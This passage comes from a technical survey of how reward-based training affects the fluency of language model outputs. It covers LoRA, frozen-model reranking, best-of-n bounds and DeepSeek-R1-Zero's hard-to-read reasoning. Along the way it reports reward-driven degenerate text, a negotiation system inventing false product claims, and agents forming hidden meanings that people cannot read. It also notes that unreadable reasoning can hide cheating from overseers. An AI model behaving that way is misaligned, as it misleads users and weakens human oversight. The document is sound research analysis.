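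Freezing the output matrix as well doesn't solve the problem. The score of token $w$ is $u_w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $u_w$ is the token's row in the output matrix. Adding $10\,u_w/\lVert u_w\rVert^2$ to $h$ raises that score by 10 without changing the matrix, though it also changes the scores of tokens with similar rows. Any trainable part that feeds into $h$ could learn to do this, including the upper layers of a model whose lower layers are frozen.

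In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model and trained only one constant vector, which they added to the hidden state after the last layer. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Training this vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one.

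The vector worked mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the reply. When the researchers put "To" at the start of the original model's reply, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the favoured first word was "Step" and the gain was smaller.

The vector applied at every position but had most of its effect at the first, partly because of the softmax function. Adding 3 to a token's score raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.83, but a probability of 0.001 only to 0.02, so a moderate bias matters mainly where the model was already likely to choose that token. The reward probably helped too, since a model that writes "To To To" would solve few equations, whereas a model that repeats a phone-number placeholder can still complete a booking. Sinii and colleagues measured accuracy and changes in token probabilities,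 but not fluency or repetition.

### Low-rank reinforcement learning

LoRA can change a model in far more ways than a constant vector can, and it learns from a task reward about as well as full training does. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compared LoRA with full training on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Even at rank 1, LoRA matched the accuracy of full training on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Results were similar for a Qwen model of the same size on a larger and harder set of problems.

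The company explains this by comparing the information in the rewards with the number of weights being trained. A policy gradient update depends on the reward only through one score per reply, which conveys roughly one bit. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 replies each, so the rewards conveyed at most 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA gave the Llama model 3 million trainable weights.

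This argument explains why LoRA can learn the task, but it gives no reason to expect good wording. An adapter with enough capacity to learn everything it can from the reward can also learn to write a particular placeholder more often, since that change can be encoded in a single number. The bound also covers only useful information, but each update changes the probabilities of tokens that had nothing to do with success.

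The trainable weights don't change gently either, since the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training. Thinking Machines Lab recorded accuracy and the length of the reasoning, and observed that models trained either way learned to check their work and backtrack, but it did not measure whether the text remained readable. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA for reinforcement learning, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and they also reported reasoning performance.

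An earlier experiment measured text quality more directly. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained LLaMA 7B on a reward model, a network that predicts which replies people prefer. With LoRA, they could drop the KL penalty without harm. Language models acting as judges preferred the replies to those of an older OpenAI model 48.2% of the time without the penalty and 46.7% to 47.5% of the time with standard forms of the penalty.

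Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself keeps the model close to its starting point. They couldn't test this because they lacked the hardware to run full training without the penalty. The judges would presumably have rejected gibberish, so the replies had not collapsed after the 100 training steps. But the reward also scored the replies themselves, which a task reward does not do. The win rate also combines fluency with helpfulness and everything else the judges consider.

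### Sparse updates

Reinforcement learning may leave most weights alone even when it is free to change them all. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this stage. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were the same to within 0.00001. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were. (Several of the methods they count as reinforcement learning, such as DPO, learn from stored pairs of better and worse replies and do not sample new ones.)

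For two models, they then repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The results were nearly identical to those of full training. One of these models solved 72.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% after full training.

The changed weights were spread across almost every matrix in every layer, so no intact module could guarantee grammar. The small share of changed weights therefore does not establish that reinforcement learning leaves the language knowledge in place and adjusts a separate part of the network. A small share of a large model is also a lot of weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, kept 86.0% of them, so about 94 billion changed. Its developers nevertheless reported that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

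Some of the sparsity comes from rounding. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports sparsity when training in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.1 leaves it unchanged. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

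Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute the sparsity to training on text that the model already considers likely. The two explanations are compatible, because such text produces small updates, and rounding erases small updates. Either way, the number of unchanged weights is a poor measure of how much the writing has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues tested accuracy but not text quality.

### Distance from the starting model

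Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier to test about a dozen possible predictors of forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before it learned a new task. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

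In the output-bias example, changing a single number by 10 is a tiny update to a model with billions of weights, but it moves the output probabilities far from the original at every step.

In the language experiments, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights learned mathematics, science questions or tool use from a reward for success, without a KL penalty. It kept nearly all of its earlier abilities, but lost many of them when supervised training brought it to the same level on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies, while supervised training pulls it towards text it might never have written.

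They support this with a theoretical result that also bears on wording. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $S$ the set of successful replies, and $q$ any model that always succeeds. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log\pi_0(S)$$

where $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$ is the original model restricted to its successful replies. The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the closest model that always succeeds is $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$ itself. It keeps the relative probabilities of all successful replies, so a fluent one stays as far ahead of a garbled one as before, just as it would under an ideal KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training ends at the closest successful model it can represent, even without a KL penalty.

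If training always behaved this way, a task reward would rarely damage wording. Zhao and colleagues' word-level network provides a rough check. Its Success rate rose from 61% to 79%. If every dialogue had the same chance of success, the smallest divergence that could produce this rise is

$$0.61\ln\frac{0.61}{0.79}+0.39\ln\frac{0.39}{0.21}\approx0.08$$

for a whole dialogue. The network's perplexity on human replies rose from 3.98 to 17.11, which corresponds to a divergence of about $\ln(17.11/3.98)\approx1.46$ per token, or 22 for a 15-word reply. (This treats the imitation-trained network as a good model of human text.) The network therefore moved hundreds of times further than its reward required. The proof assumes exact updates and a convex set of possible models, whereas real training estimates each update from a few samples and shares weights between contexts.

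The Qwen model's stable scores suggest that large pretrained models stay closer to the ideal. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with tests of knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions, not fluency or repetition. None of these tests covered the rewarded task, where degenerate text is most likely to appear, so a model could pass them all and still write unreadable solutions to mathematics problems.

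### Keeping only the main direction

Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of rank-1 changes, which a standard calculation can sort by size. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps only the largest of these changes. They cite earlier work in which the largest one accounted for nearly all of the gain in reasoning, and they investigated what the others do.

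They took models trained on verifiable rewards and kept only the largest component of each matrix's update. In the table, "full" is the trained model and "rank-1" is the version with the reduced updates.

| Model | Instructions, full | Instructions, rank-1 | Knowledge, full | Knowledge, rank-1 | Safety, full | Safety, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
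| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 | 31.6 | 78.0 | 74.8 | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 | 46.7 | 86.5 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 | 55.0 | 76.6 | 73.9 | 54.9 | 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 | 57.7 | 61.5 | 67.8 | 45.2 | 66.1 |

For the four Qwen-based models, 11 of the 12 scores fell. The Llama model improved on two of its three scores, but its training also included supervised stages. Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller components preserve abilities outside mathematics.

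The method could also explain the losses. The largest component is only a small part of the full update, so the researchers scaled it up to match the full update's overall size. Amplifying a change in one direction that much might do harm that the original, smaller change did not. In either case, the simpler update was not less harmful. The study did not measure fluency, and a model can write fluent English while failing to follow an instruction.

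### Indirect evidence from supervised training

Studies of supervised fine-tuning are weaker evidence about the effects of task rewards, because they train the model on examples of what to write. But some of them measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text, which the reinforcement learning studies do not.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained English-capable models on new material, mainly Korean, and defined forgetting as the rise in average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on the older kinds of text. On a Qwen model with half a billion weights, LoRA reduced forgetting by only 12.0% compared with full training, and the model learned 27.1% less of the new material.

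Most of that small benefit came from keeping the output matrix fixed, as LoRA does by default. When Han and colleagues made it trainable at the same learning rate, forgetting rose from 0.121 to 2.820. Perplexity on the old text then increased 17-fold, rather than by 13%.

But a fixed output matrix was not enough by itself. When the researchers froze this matrix in a different model, TinyLlama, and trained everything else at LoRA's high learning rate, the loss rose by 5.13, which multiplies perplexity by about 170. Under LoRA, the loss rose by 0.062. At the lower rate suited to full training, freezing the output matrix removed 47.0% of the forgetting. Freezing the bottom layers of the Qwen model led to more forgetting and less learning than ordinary training.

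The cause they identify may matter less in reinforcement learning. When a model trains on Korean text, an English word is almost never the correct next token, so nearly every update lowers its score slightly. The Adam optimiser enlarges small changes that keep the same sign, and they add up. A policy gradient with a baseline lowers the scores of unsampled words after a good reply but raises them after a bad one, so many of these changes should cancel.

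LoRA did much better in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which trained models to work out relationships between people in short stories. Fully trained models lost their ability to predict Wikipedia text, while models trained with LoRA largely kept it. The smaller Pythia models still got worse with LoRA, but the smaller GPT-2 models did not. The study attributes this difference to which matrices were adapted, since the Pythia adapters also changed the attention output. Knowing only that a model was trained with LoRA is therefore not enough to predict how much language it will keep.

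### Gibberish from a frozen language model

In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that a frozen language model produced nonsense when its output was optimized for a reward. They used the model to generate short instructions, or prompts, that would make a second language model perform a task well. The prompt generator was distilGPT-2, whose 82 million weights were frozen. Reinforcement learning changed only a small network placed between its last hidden state and its output matrix.

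In one task, GPT-2-xl, a frozen model with 1.5 billion weights, rewrote negative restaurant reviews as positive ones and vice versa. The reward for a learned prompt depended on how well the rewritten sentence kept the content and achieved the new tone. One of these prompts was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The prompts' average perplexity under GPT-2 was about 254,000. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so by this average it assigned the prompts a lower probability than uniform random guessing would.

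When the researchers restricted the prompt-writing model to fluent prompts, perplexity fell to 82.1, but the content score of the rewritten reviews also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4. The gibberish therefore helped with the task, unlike the repeated words in Lee and colleagues' translation game.

This is a valid counterexample to the claim that a frozen language model must write good text, but it is weaker evidence of drift. LoRA starts from the original model's behaviour, whereas a newly inserted network may scramble the output before any reward arrives, so these prompts might never have been fluent. The prompts also didn't need to be readable by people, and at two to five tokens they were too short to show how a long reply would deteriorate.

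A model with no trainable weights produced the rewritten reviews, and most of them were grammatical. Deng and colleagues compared them with the output of DiRR, a version of GPT-2 whose weights had been trained with a reward. Automatic classifiers scored the tone and grammar, and another model scored how much of the content survived.

| System | Content | Tone | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiRR, trained weights | 78.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 |
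| Frozen GPT-2-xl, no prompt | 37.4 | 94.8 | 97.6 |
| Frozen GPT-2-xl, human-written prompts | 64.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 |
| Frozen GPT-2-xl, learned prompts | 72.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 |
| Frozen GPT-2-small, learned prompts | 60.0 | 96.4 | 89.0 |

Deng and colleagues suggest that freezing the model preserved its fluency. Model size can't be the main reason, because the smallest GPT-2 scored almost as high as the largest. The gap was much narrower in human ratings, where the frozen model scored 4.80 out of 5 for fluency and DiRR scored 4.64. DiRR kept more of the content, and its training differed in other ways, so freezing may not explain the whole gap.

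Learned prompts also lowered fluency, from 97.6 with no prompt to 89.5. Some loss may be unavoidable when a model has to stay close to a badly written review. But changing only the input can damage the text more seriously, as happened with the frozen decoders of latent-action networks.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare full, partial and low-rank reinforcement learning on the same task and report fluency or repetition. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) comes closest in design. It trained either all of a model's weights, a rank-4 LoRA, or one constant vector per layer, and evaluated the resulting models on mathematics problems.

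A useful version of the experiment would also include a model with frozen lower layers and a reward that can be high even when the text is broken, such as the Success rate on MultiWOZ. It would compare the models at equal reward, because a method may preserve wording only because it learns less. It would also measure repeated phrases and human ratings of readability on the rewarded task, which forgetting benchmarks do not cover.

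## Selecting from what a frozen language model offers

Deng and colleagues' frozen model wrote gibberish because a trainable network sat between the model and its output. A stricter design has nothing trainable there. The frozen model generates whole sentences, and the reward affects only which of them the system uses, as in Lewis and colleagues' rollouts. Other systems apply the reward word by word, which protects the wording less.

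### Reranking captions

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) compared selection with reward training in a guessing game. A speaker network and a listener network see the same two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker sends a message and the listener picks a scene. The speaker earns 1 if the listener is right and −1 otherwise.

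The pictures came from 10,000 scenes with about six human captions each. On a test set of 1,000 similar-looking pairs, human listeners picked the right picture 81% of the time when given a random human caption of the target. With captions chosen to tell the two pictures apart, they were right 97% of the time.

All the English-speaking networks started from a small recurrent captioning model that sees only the target. The researchers then used the reward in three ways:

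- Reward tuning changes all the captioner's weights with REINFORCE, with or without a KL penalty.
- Multitask training combines the reward with imitation of human captions, which has a weight of 0.1 or 1.
- Reranking freezes the captioner and draws 20 captions from it. A separate network, trained with REINFORCE, sees both pictures and picks one caption.

There were two kinds of reranker. The product of experts chooses caption $s$ with probability

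$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\propto p_{\text{task}}(s\mid u,t)\;p_{\text{cap}}(s\mid u_t)^{\lambda}$$

where $u$ is the pair of pictures, $t$ says which is the target, $u_t$ is the target picture, $p_{\text{cap}}$ is the frozen captioner's probability, and $p_{\text{task}}$ is a learned score for how well the caption suits this pair. The noisy channel reranker uses

$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\propto p(t\mid s,u)\;p_{\text{cap}}(s\mid u_t)$$

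where $p(t\mid s,u)$ is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener who reads $s$ is to pick the target.

The table gives results on the similar-looking pairs. "Partner" is the listener network trained together with the speaker. Structural drift is measured by the log-probability of the messages under a language model, and semantic drift by their log-probability under a model that also sees the target. Lower log-probabilities mean more drift.

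| Speaker | Correct, partner | Correct, people | Structural score | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner alone | 77% | 78% | −8.63 | −7.72 |
| Reward tuning | 82% | 62% | −442.00 | −279.55 |
| Reward tuning, KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.75 | −10.78 |
| Multitask, imitation weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | −18.08 | −19.67 |
| Multitask, imitation weight 1 | 90% | 69% | −10.68 | −10.64 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92% | 81% | −10.18 | −8.79 |
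| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91% | 78% | −8.95 | −7.94 |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 86% | −10.02 | −8.59 |

People understood the unmodified captioner better than any speaker with reward-tuned weights. They understood the noisy channel reranker even better, and its gain over the captioner was statistically significant. Reward tuning without a penalty produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with "camping" repeated many more times.

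Freezing doesn't explain the whole difference in accuracy. The rerankers saw both pictures, while the reward-tuned speaker saw only the target, so it couldn't adapt its message to the other picture. The two approaches were also closer on drift than on accuracy. With full-weight imitation, the multitask speaker's structural score was almost as good as that of the product of experts without its language term. The rerankers had a clearer advantage on the semantic score.

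A different language model might have given "camping camping camping" a better score. In examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model with 13 billion weights gave one of the lowest perplexities to a text made up of repetitions.

### Private meanings in correct English

A reranker can change what words mean without writing new sentences. For example, the product of experts with $\lambda=0$ sent "the tent is in the tree" to describe a tent on the ground. A captioner occasionally makes such mistakes, and a reranker can favour them if its partner has learned to interpret them.

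Lazaridou and colleagues then removed the captioner's mistakes by having the reranker choose among up to five human captions of the target, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only the reranker and the listener's ordinary weights, the listener was right 88% of the time and people 92%. When the reward could also change how both networks processed the pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and human accuracy fell to 88%.

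In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one. The speaker and listener must have attached some further meaning to the sentence, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. This is easy to do because choosing between two pictures takes one bit, and a choice among five captions can carry more than two bits regardless of what the captions mean. The researchers call this pragmatic drift, and neither of their two drift scores would detect it.

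A listener that can't adapt makes such agreements harder to form. When the researchers trained a listener to distinguish human captions and then froze it, the product of experts' score with people rose from 81% to 86%. The score of the reward-tuned speaker with a KL penalty rose from 69% to 75%, but the multitask speaker's fell from 71% to 68%. The product of experts scored 93% with the frozen listener, so some of its success there still depended on that listener's peculiarities.

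### How far selection can move the output

The simplest form of selection is best-of-n, which draws $n$ replies from the frozen model and uses the one with the highest reward. A reply can't be chosen unless it is among the samples, so selection makes it at most $n$ times as probable as it was under the frozen model. If a garbled reply has a probability of $10^{-9}$, best-of-16 can raise this to at most $1.6\times10^{-8}$, however much reward the reply earns. A KL penalty sets no such limit, since a large enough reward can outweigh it.

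The KL divergence from the frozen model has a limit too. Rank all possible replies by reward, and let $u$ be the share of the model's output that scores below a given reply. If every reply is individually rare, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single sample, and the highest of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

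For $n=16$, the divergence is about 1.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Reaching 20 nats, the level at which some researchers have discarded a reward-trained model, would take more than a billion samples per reply.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely replies and one has a higher reward. As $n$ grows, selection almost always returns that reply, and the divergence approaches $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely reply. For long texts $\delta$ is usually tiny, so the formula is nearly exact.

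These limits are less reassuring when the frozen model often produces bad text. If 5% of its replies are incoherent and those receive the highest rewards, best-of-16 will select an incoherent one $1-0.95^{16}\approx56\%$ of the time.

If the reward is pass-or-fail and selection chooses at random among the replies that pass, it preserves the relative probabilities of all successful replies. Policy gradient training does this only under ideal conditions. Zhao and colleagues' network succeeded in 61% of dialogues before reinforcement learning. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, choosing the better of two would succeed 85% of the time, compared with 79% for word-level training. But a real booking system can't check success before it sends a reply, because success depends on the rest of the conversation.

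### Predicting which reply will pay off

Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, dealt with this by training a second network, called a Q-function, to estimate how much reward will eventually follow a given reply. Their system plays the seller in CraigslistBargain. They first trained GPT-2 medium to imitate the recorded dialogues, then left it unchanged. The reward is ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, minus 20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection.

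The Q-function learned from recorded human dialogues, without a simulated buyer. In the simplest version, training moves its estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_i \bar Q(s',a_i)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $s'$ is the conversation after the buyer's answer, and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the Q-function. The candidates $a_i$ are replies that GPT-2 proposed. This restriction matters because a Q-function trained on human sentences may give a meaningless string a very high value by mistake.

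At each turn, GPT-2 drafts five replies, and the system combines each with five possible prices. It then picks one of the 25 combinations with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, because always picking the one with the highest $Q$ had made the replies too similar.

This version closed 82% of its deals against five simulated buyers and earned an average of 65% of the list price, counting failed deals as zero. GPT-2 alone closed 33% and earned 21%. Sixteen people also negotiated twice with each of three systems and rated them from 1 to 5.

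| System | Fluency | Coherence | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 4.31 | 3.91 | 3.47 |
| GPT-2 alone | 4.06 | 2.66 | 2.50 |
| He and colleagues' act-level system, rewarded for its own gain | 3.56 | 2.47 | 2.13 |

Selection greatly improved coherence and left fluency about the same. Some of the improvement may come from the prices, which CHAI draws from the range between 70% and 100% of the previous offer. He and colleagues' system used sentences written by people but still received a low fluency rating, which suggests that raters also gave lower fluency ratings to replies that didn't fit the conversation.

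Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in CHAI's objective makes it choose true sentences. In one sample dialogue, the seller's advertisement mentions only that the phone is in great condition and that the seller is upgrading to a newer one. CHAI, writing as the seller, adds that the phone was bought new from an Apple store and used for just a month.

### Adjusting every word

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, applied learned values to single tokens. One copy of GPT-2 small learns to imitate the training text, and the reward never changes it. A second copy learns from the same text and its recorded rewards to predict values. When the system writes, it combines them:

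$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto\pi_0(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))}$$

Here $h$ is the text so far, $a$ is a possible next token, $\pi_0$ is the imitation-trained model, $Q$ is the predicted reward after choosing $a$, and $V$ is the predicted reward before the choice. A larger $\beta$ gives the reward more influence, the opposite of its effect in the KL penalty.

Unlike best-of-n, this formula sets no fixed limit on how much it can raise a token's probability. If one token's $Q$ is 1 higher than another's, the formula multiplies its relative probability by 55 at $\beta=4$ and by almost 9 million at $\beta=16$. A mistake in the value network can therefore make an ungrammatical token likely at any step, even if the imitation-trained model gave it a very low probability.

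In a game of asking questions about a picture, the wording got little worse as the reward rose. On a version that penalised yes-or-no questions, the average reward improved from −10.85 to −5.57, while the overlap with human questions, measured by ROUGE-L (a relative of BLEU), fell only from 27 to 25.

On Reddit comments, the result depended on $\beta$. With a reward for avoiding toxic language, ROUGE-L was 7 after imitation and still 7 at $\beta=8$, but 0.35 at $\beta=32$. With a reward for upvotes, it had fallen to 2 by $\beta=4$. Low overlap doesn't prove that the text is broken, but readers did notice a loss of variety. They judged sets of non-toxic comments written at $\beta=4$ more diverse than sets written at $\beta=32$ in 282 of 289 comparisons.

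A simpler value method in the same experiments scored exactly zero on every measure of overlap at $\beta=32$, including one on which nearly all ordinary English scores at least 0.7. It probably produced empty comments, which can't be toxic.

*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) shows that an outside score can abruptly overwhelm a language model. The score favoured word sequences typical of a chosen style and was unrelated to any task. For *Don Quixote*, perplexity under the base model was 43 without the score, 21 with the score at a weight of 0.1, and above 1,500 at a weight of 0.8. For news headlines, perplexity reached at least 25,000.

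### Cutting the vocabulary first

Another way to use a fixed language model is to let it rule out words. Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Natural Language Generation with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, called their version TrufLL. At each step, the language model removes every word it considers too unlikely, and a second network, the policy, chooses among the rest:

$$\pi^-(w)=\frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\sum_{v\in V^-}\pi_\theta(v)}\quad\text{for } w\in V^-$$

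Here $V^-$ is the set of words that remain and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which learns from the reward alone and is never trained to imitate human text. This method is a weaker form of freezing than reranking, because a trained network picks each word.

The policy saw a picture and an answer, and had to write a question that would lead a separate question-answering model to give that answer. For photographs, the fixed language model was GPT-2 with 100 example questions in its prompt. The policy could not choose words with a probability below 0.75% under GPT-2, which left at most 133 of the 14,810 words in the vocabulary.

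| Training | Correct answer obtained |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 38% |
| Imitation, then reward | 41% |
| Reward only | 1% |
| Reward and KL penalty towards GPT-2 | 1% |
| Reward, GPT-2 cuts the vocabulary | 34% |

Without imitation or truncation, the policy generated "Amazing" repeatedly. With truncation, it generated the question "What color can these cats look like in real life?" for a picture of a black cat. Fifty-three people compared the systems' questions in pairs. They preferred TrufLL's language to the imitation-trained network's 47% of the time, but thought its question suited the picture and answer better only 23% of the time.

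The policy apparently hadn't learned much English of its own. Martin and colleagues tried to train a version that could work without the filter, using a language model of the task's own questions. On photographs, it succeeded 7% of the time, against 35% with the filter, and placed only 8% of its probability on words the filter would have allowed. On a simpler task with 86 words, it placed 96% of its probability on allowed words, and success fell only from 56% to 50%. The two versions were also trained differently, which may explain part of the failure.

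The filter checks only one word at a time, so it allows a sentence in which every word is barely acceptable. It also allows repetition wherever the language model assigns it a high probability. On the simpler task, the policy generated nearly the same question each time it was given the same picture and answer.

### Selection with current models

Work on larger models suggests applying the reward less often. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, trained value models to guide frozen Qwen3 and Llama 3 models towards helpful, harmless and honest replies. Each value model scores only the frozen model's most likely next tokens, and only at positions where the next-token entropy is high.

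Guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results. On a test of helpfulness, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 2.39, as scored by a separate reward model. The average rose to 9.70 when the value model guided every token and to 11.07 when it guided only some. Raising the reward's weight while guiding every token could make replies worse. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to noise from the value model at points where the frozen model already gave one token nearly all the probability.

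The gains also depended on how well the frozen model wrote. Between 17% and 21% of three-word sequences in the Llama base models' replies were repeats, compared with 3% to 7% for Qwen3. On the helpfulness test, guidance raised the 3-billion-weight Llama model's score from −12.50 to 1.37, far below the 11.06 of the version its developers had trained to follow instructions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, select longer pieces of text. Their method draws four replies from a frozen model and keeps the one that a small reward model scores highest. It then cuts that reply at a random point, has the frozen model rewrite everything after the cut, and scores the result. The new version replaces the old one whenever it scores higher, and occasionally when it scores lower. Repeating this indefinitely would sample from the KL-penalised optimum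 without any training, but the researchers stop after 12 rewrites.

This raised the instruction-following score of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model from 8.8 to 44.5. The scores measure overall quality, not fluency alone, but they would be unlikely to have risen so much if the replies had become repetitive.

### Costs and missing answers

Reward training takes a lot of computation once, whereas selection adds computation to every reply. Best-of-16 needs 16 complete drafts. Wang and colleagues' method increased the time per open-ended question from 21 to 415 seconds on the Qwen3 model. Guiding a few tokens takes less computation, and Hu and colleagues matched the quality of best-of-8 with about twice the computation of ordinary generation. The value model also has to be in memory, which roughly doubled memory use.

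More computation helps little if the frozen model almost never produces a good answer. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will solve it at most 16 times in a million with best-of-16. On a set of mathematics problems, the rewriting method raised the share of Llama-3-8B's replies with an answer in the required format from 3.2% to 28.5%, but raised accuracy only from 1.6% to 4.2%. The model could evidently produce the format much more easily than correct solutions, although the reward model may also have held accuracy down by failing to recognise correct solutions.

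Lazaridou and colleagues expected the same difficulty with general language models such as GPT-2. Their captioner was given the target picture, so most of its 20 captions were at least relevant, but a general model's samples may have nothing to do with the task. Reinforcement learning has the same limit at first. Once a sample succeeds, though, training makes successes more common in the next batch, while a frozen model's success rate stays the same.

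Developers can avoid the extra computation for each reply by training the generator to imitate its own selected replies. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers did this. With this training, the generator is no longer frozen, and the limits on how far it can move from the original grow with each round. Even if the imitation is perfect, two rounds of best-of-16 can make a reply up to 256 times as probable as it was at the start.

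## Unreadable reasoning in models rewarded for correct answers

Selection helps little with problems that a frozen model almost never solves, so developers of reasoning models train the weights, usually with RLVR. The model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, and a program checks only the answer. This recreates the conditions of the early dialogue experiments, because a readable chain earns no more reward than an unreadable one that leads to the same answer.

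Users rarely need to read the chain of thought, but developers and outside evaluators do, because it may reveal cheating that the final answer doesn't. Developers may also have smaller, cheaper models read it, so *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* proposes that strong models should write reasoning that weaker models can follow.

The reward changes the reasoning even though the program never reads it. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $z$ and answer $y$, the policy gradient is

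$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(y)-b\big)\big(\nabla\log p(z\mid x)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for the answer and $b$ is the baseline. The same reward multiplies both terms, so a correct answer reinforces odd wording in the reasoning, just as a successful booking reinforces a stutter.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the best-known case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a model trained to predict text. It skipped the usual supervised training on worked solutions because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek then rewarded the model equally for giving a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

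The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The base model had learned from a lot of text in both languages, and a correct step in either one can lead to the right answer. Training also relied on a single score for each reply, and replies could run to 65,536 tokens late in training. The KL penalty for drifting from a reference model was weak (coefficient 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without limiting its total size.

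Some changes in wording were harmless because a person can still follow the reasoning easily. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as the model rechecked its work more often.

DeepSeek used two remedies in the next model, DeepSeek-R1. The company first trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included DeepSeek-R1-Zero's own reasoning after filtering and correction by human annotators. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward:

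$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

Even small differences in this reward can have a large effect. Suppose 16 replies to an English prompt are all correct, but half of the chains of thought are entirely in English and the other half are 98% English. The rewards differ by only 0.02, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if half of the answers had been right and half wrong.

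DeepSeek tested the language reward on a model with 7 billion weights that had already learned from the readable examples. During reinforcement learning, the model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward, but its consistency remained stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both versions, while coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. Supervised training on readable reasoning therefore gave the model a good starting point but did not keep its language consistent during reinforcement learning.

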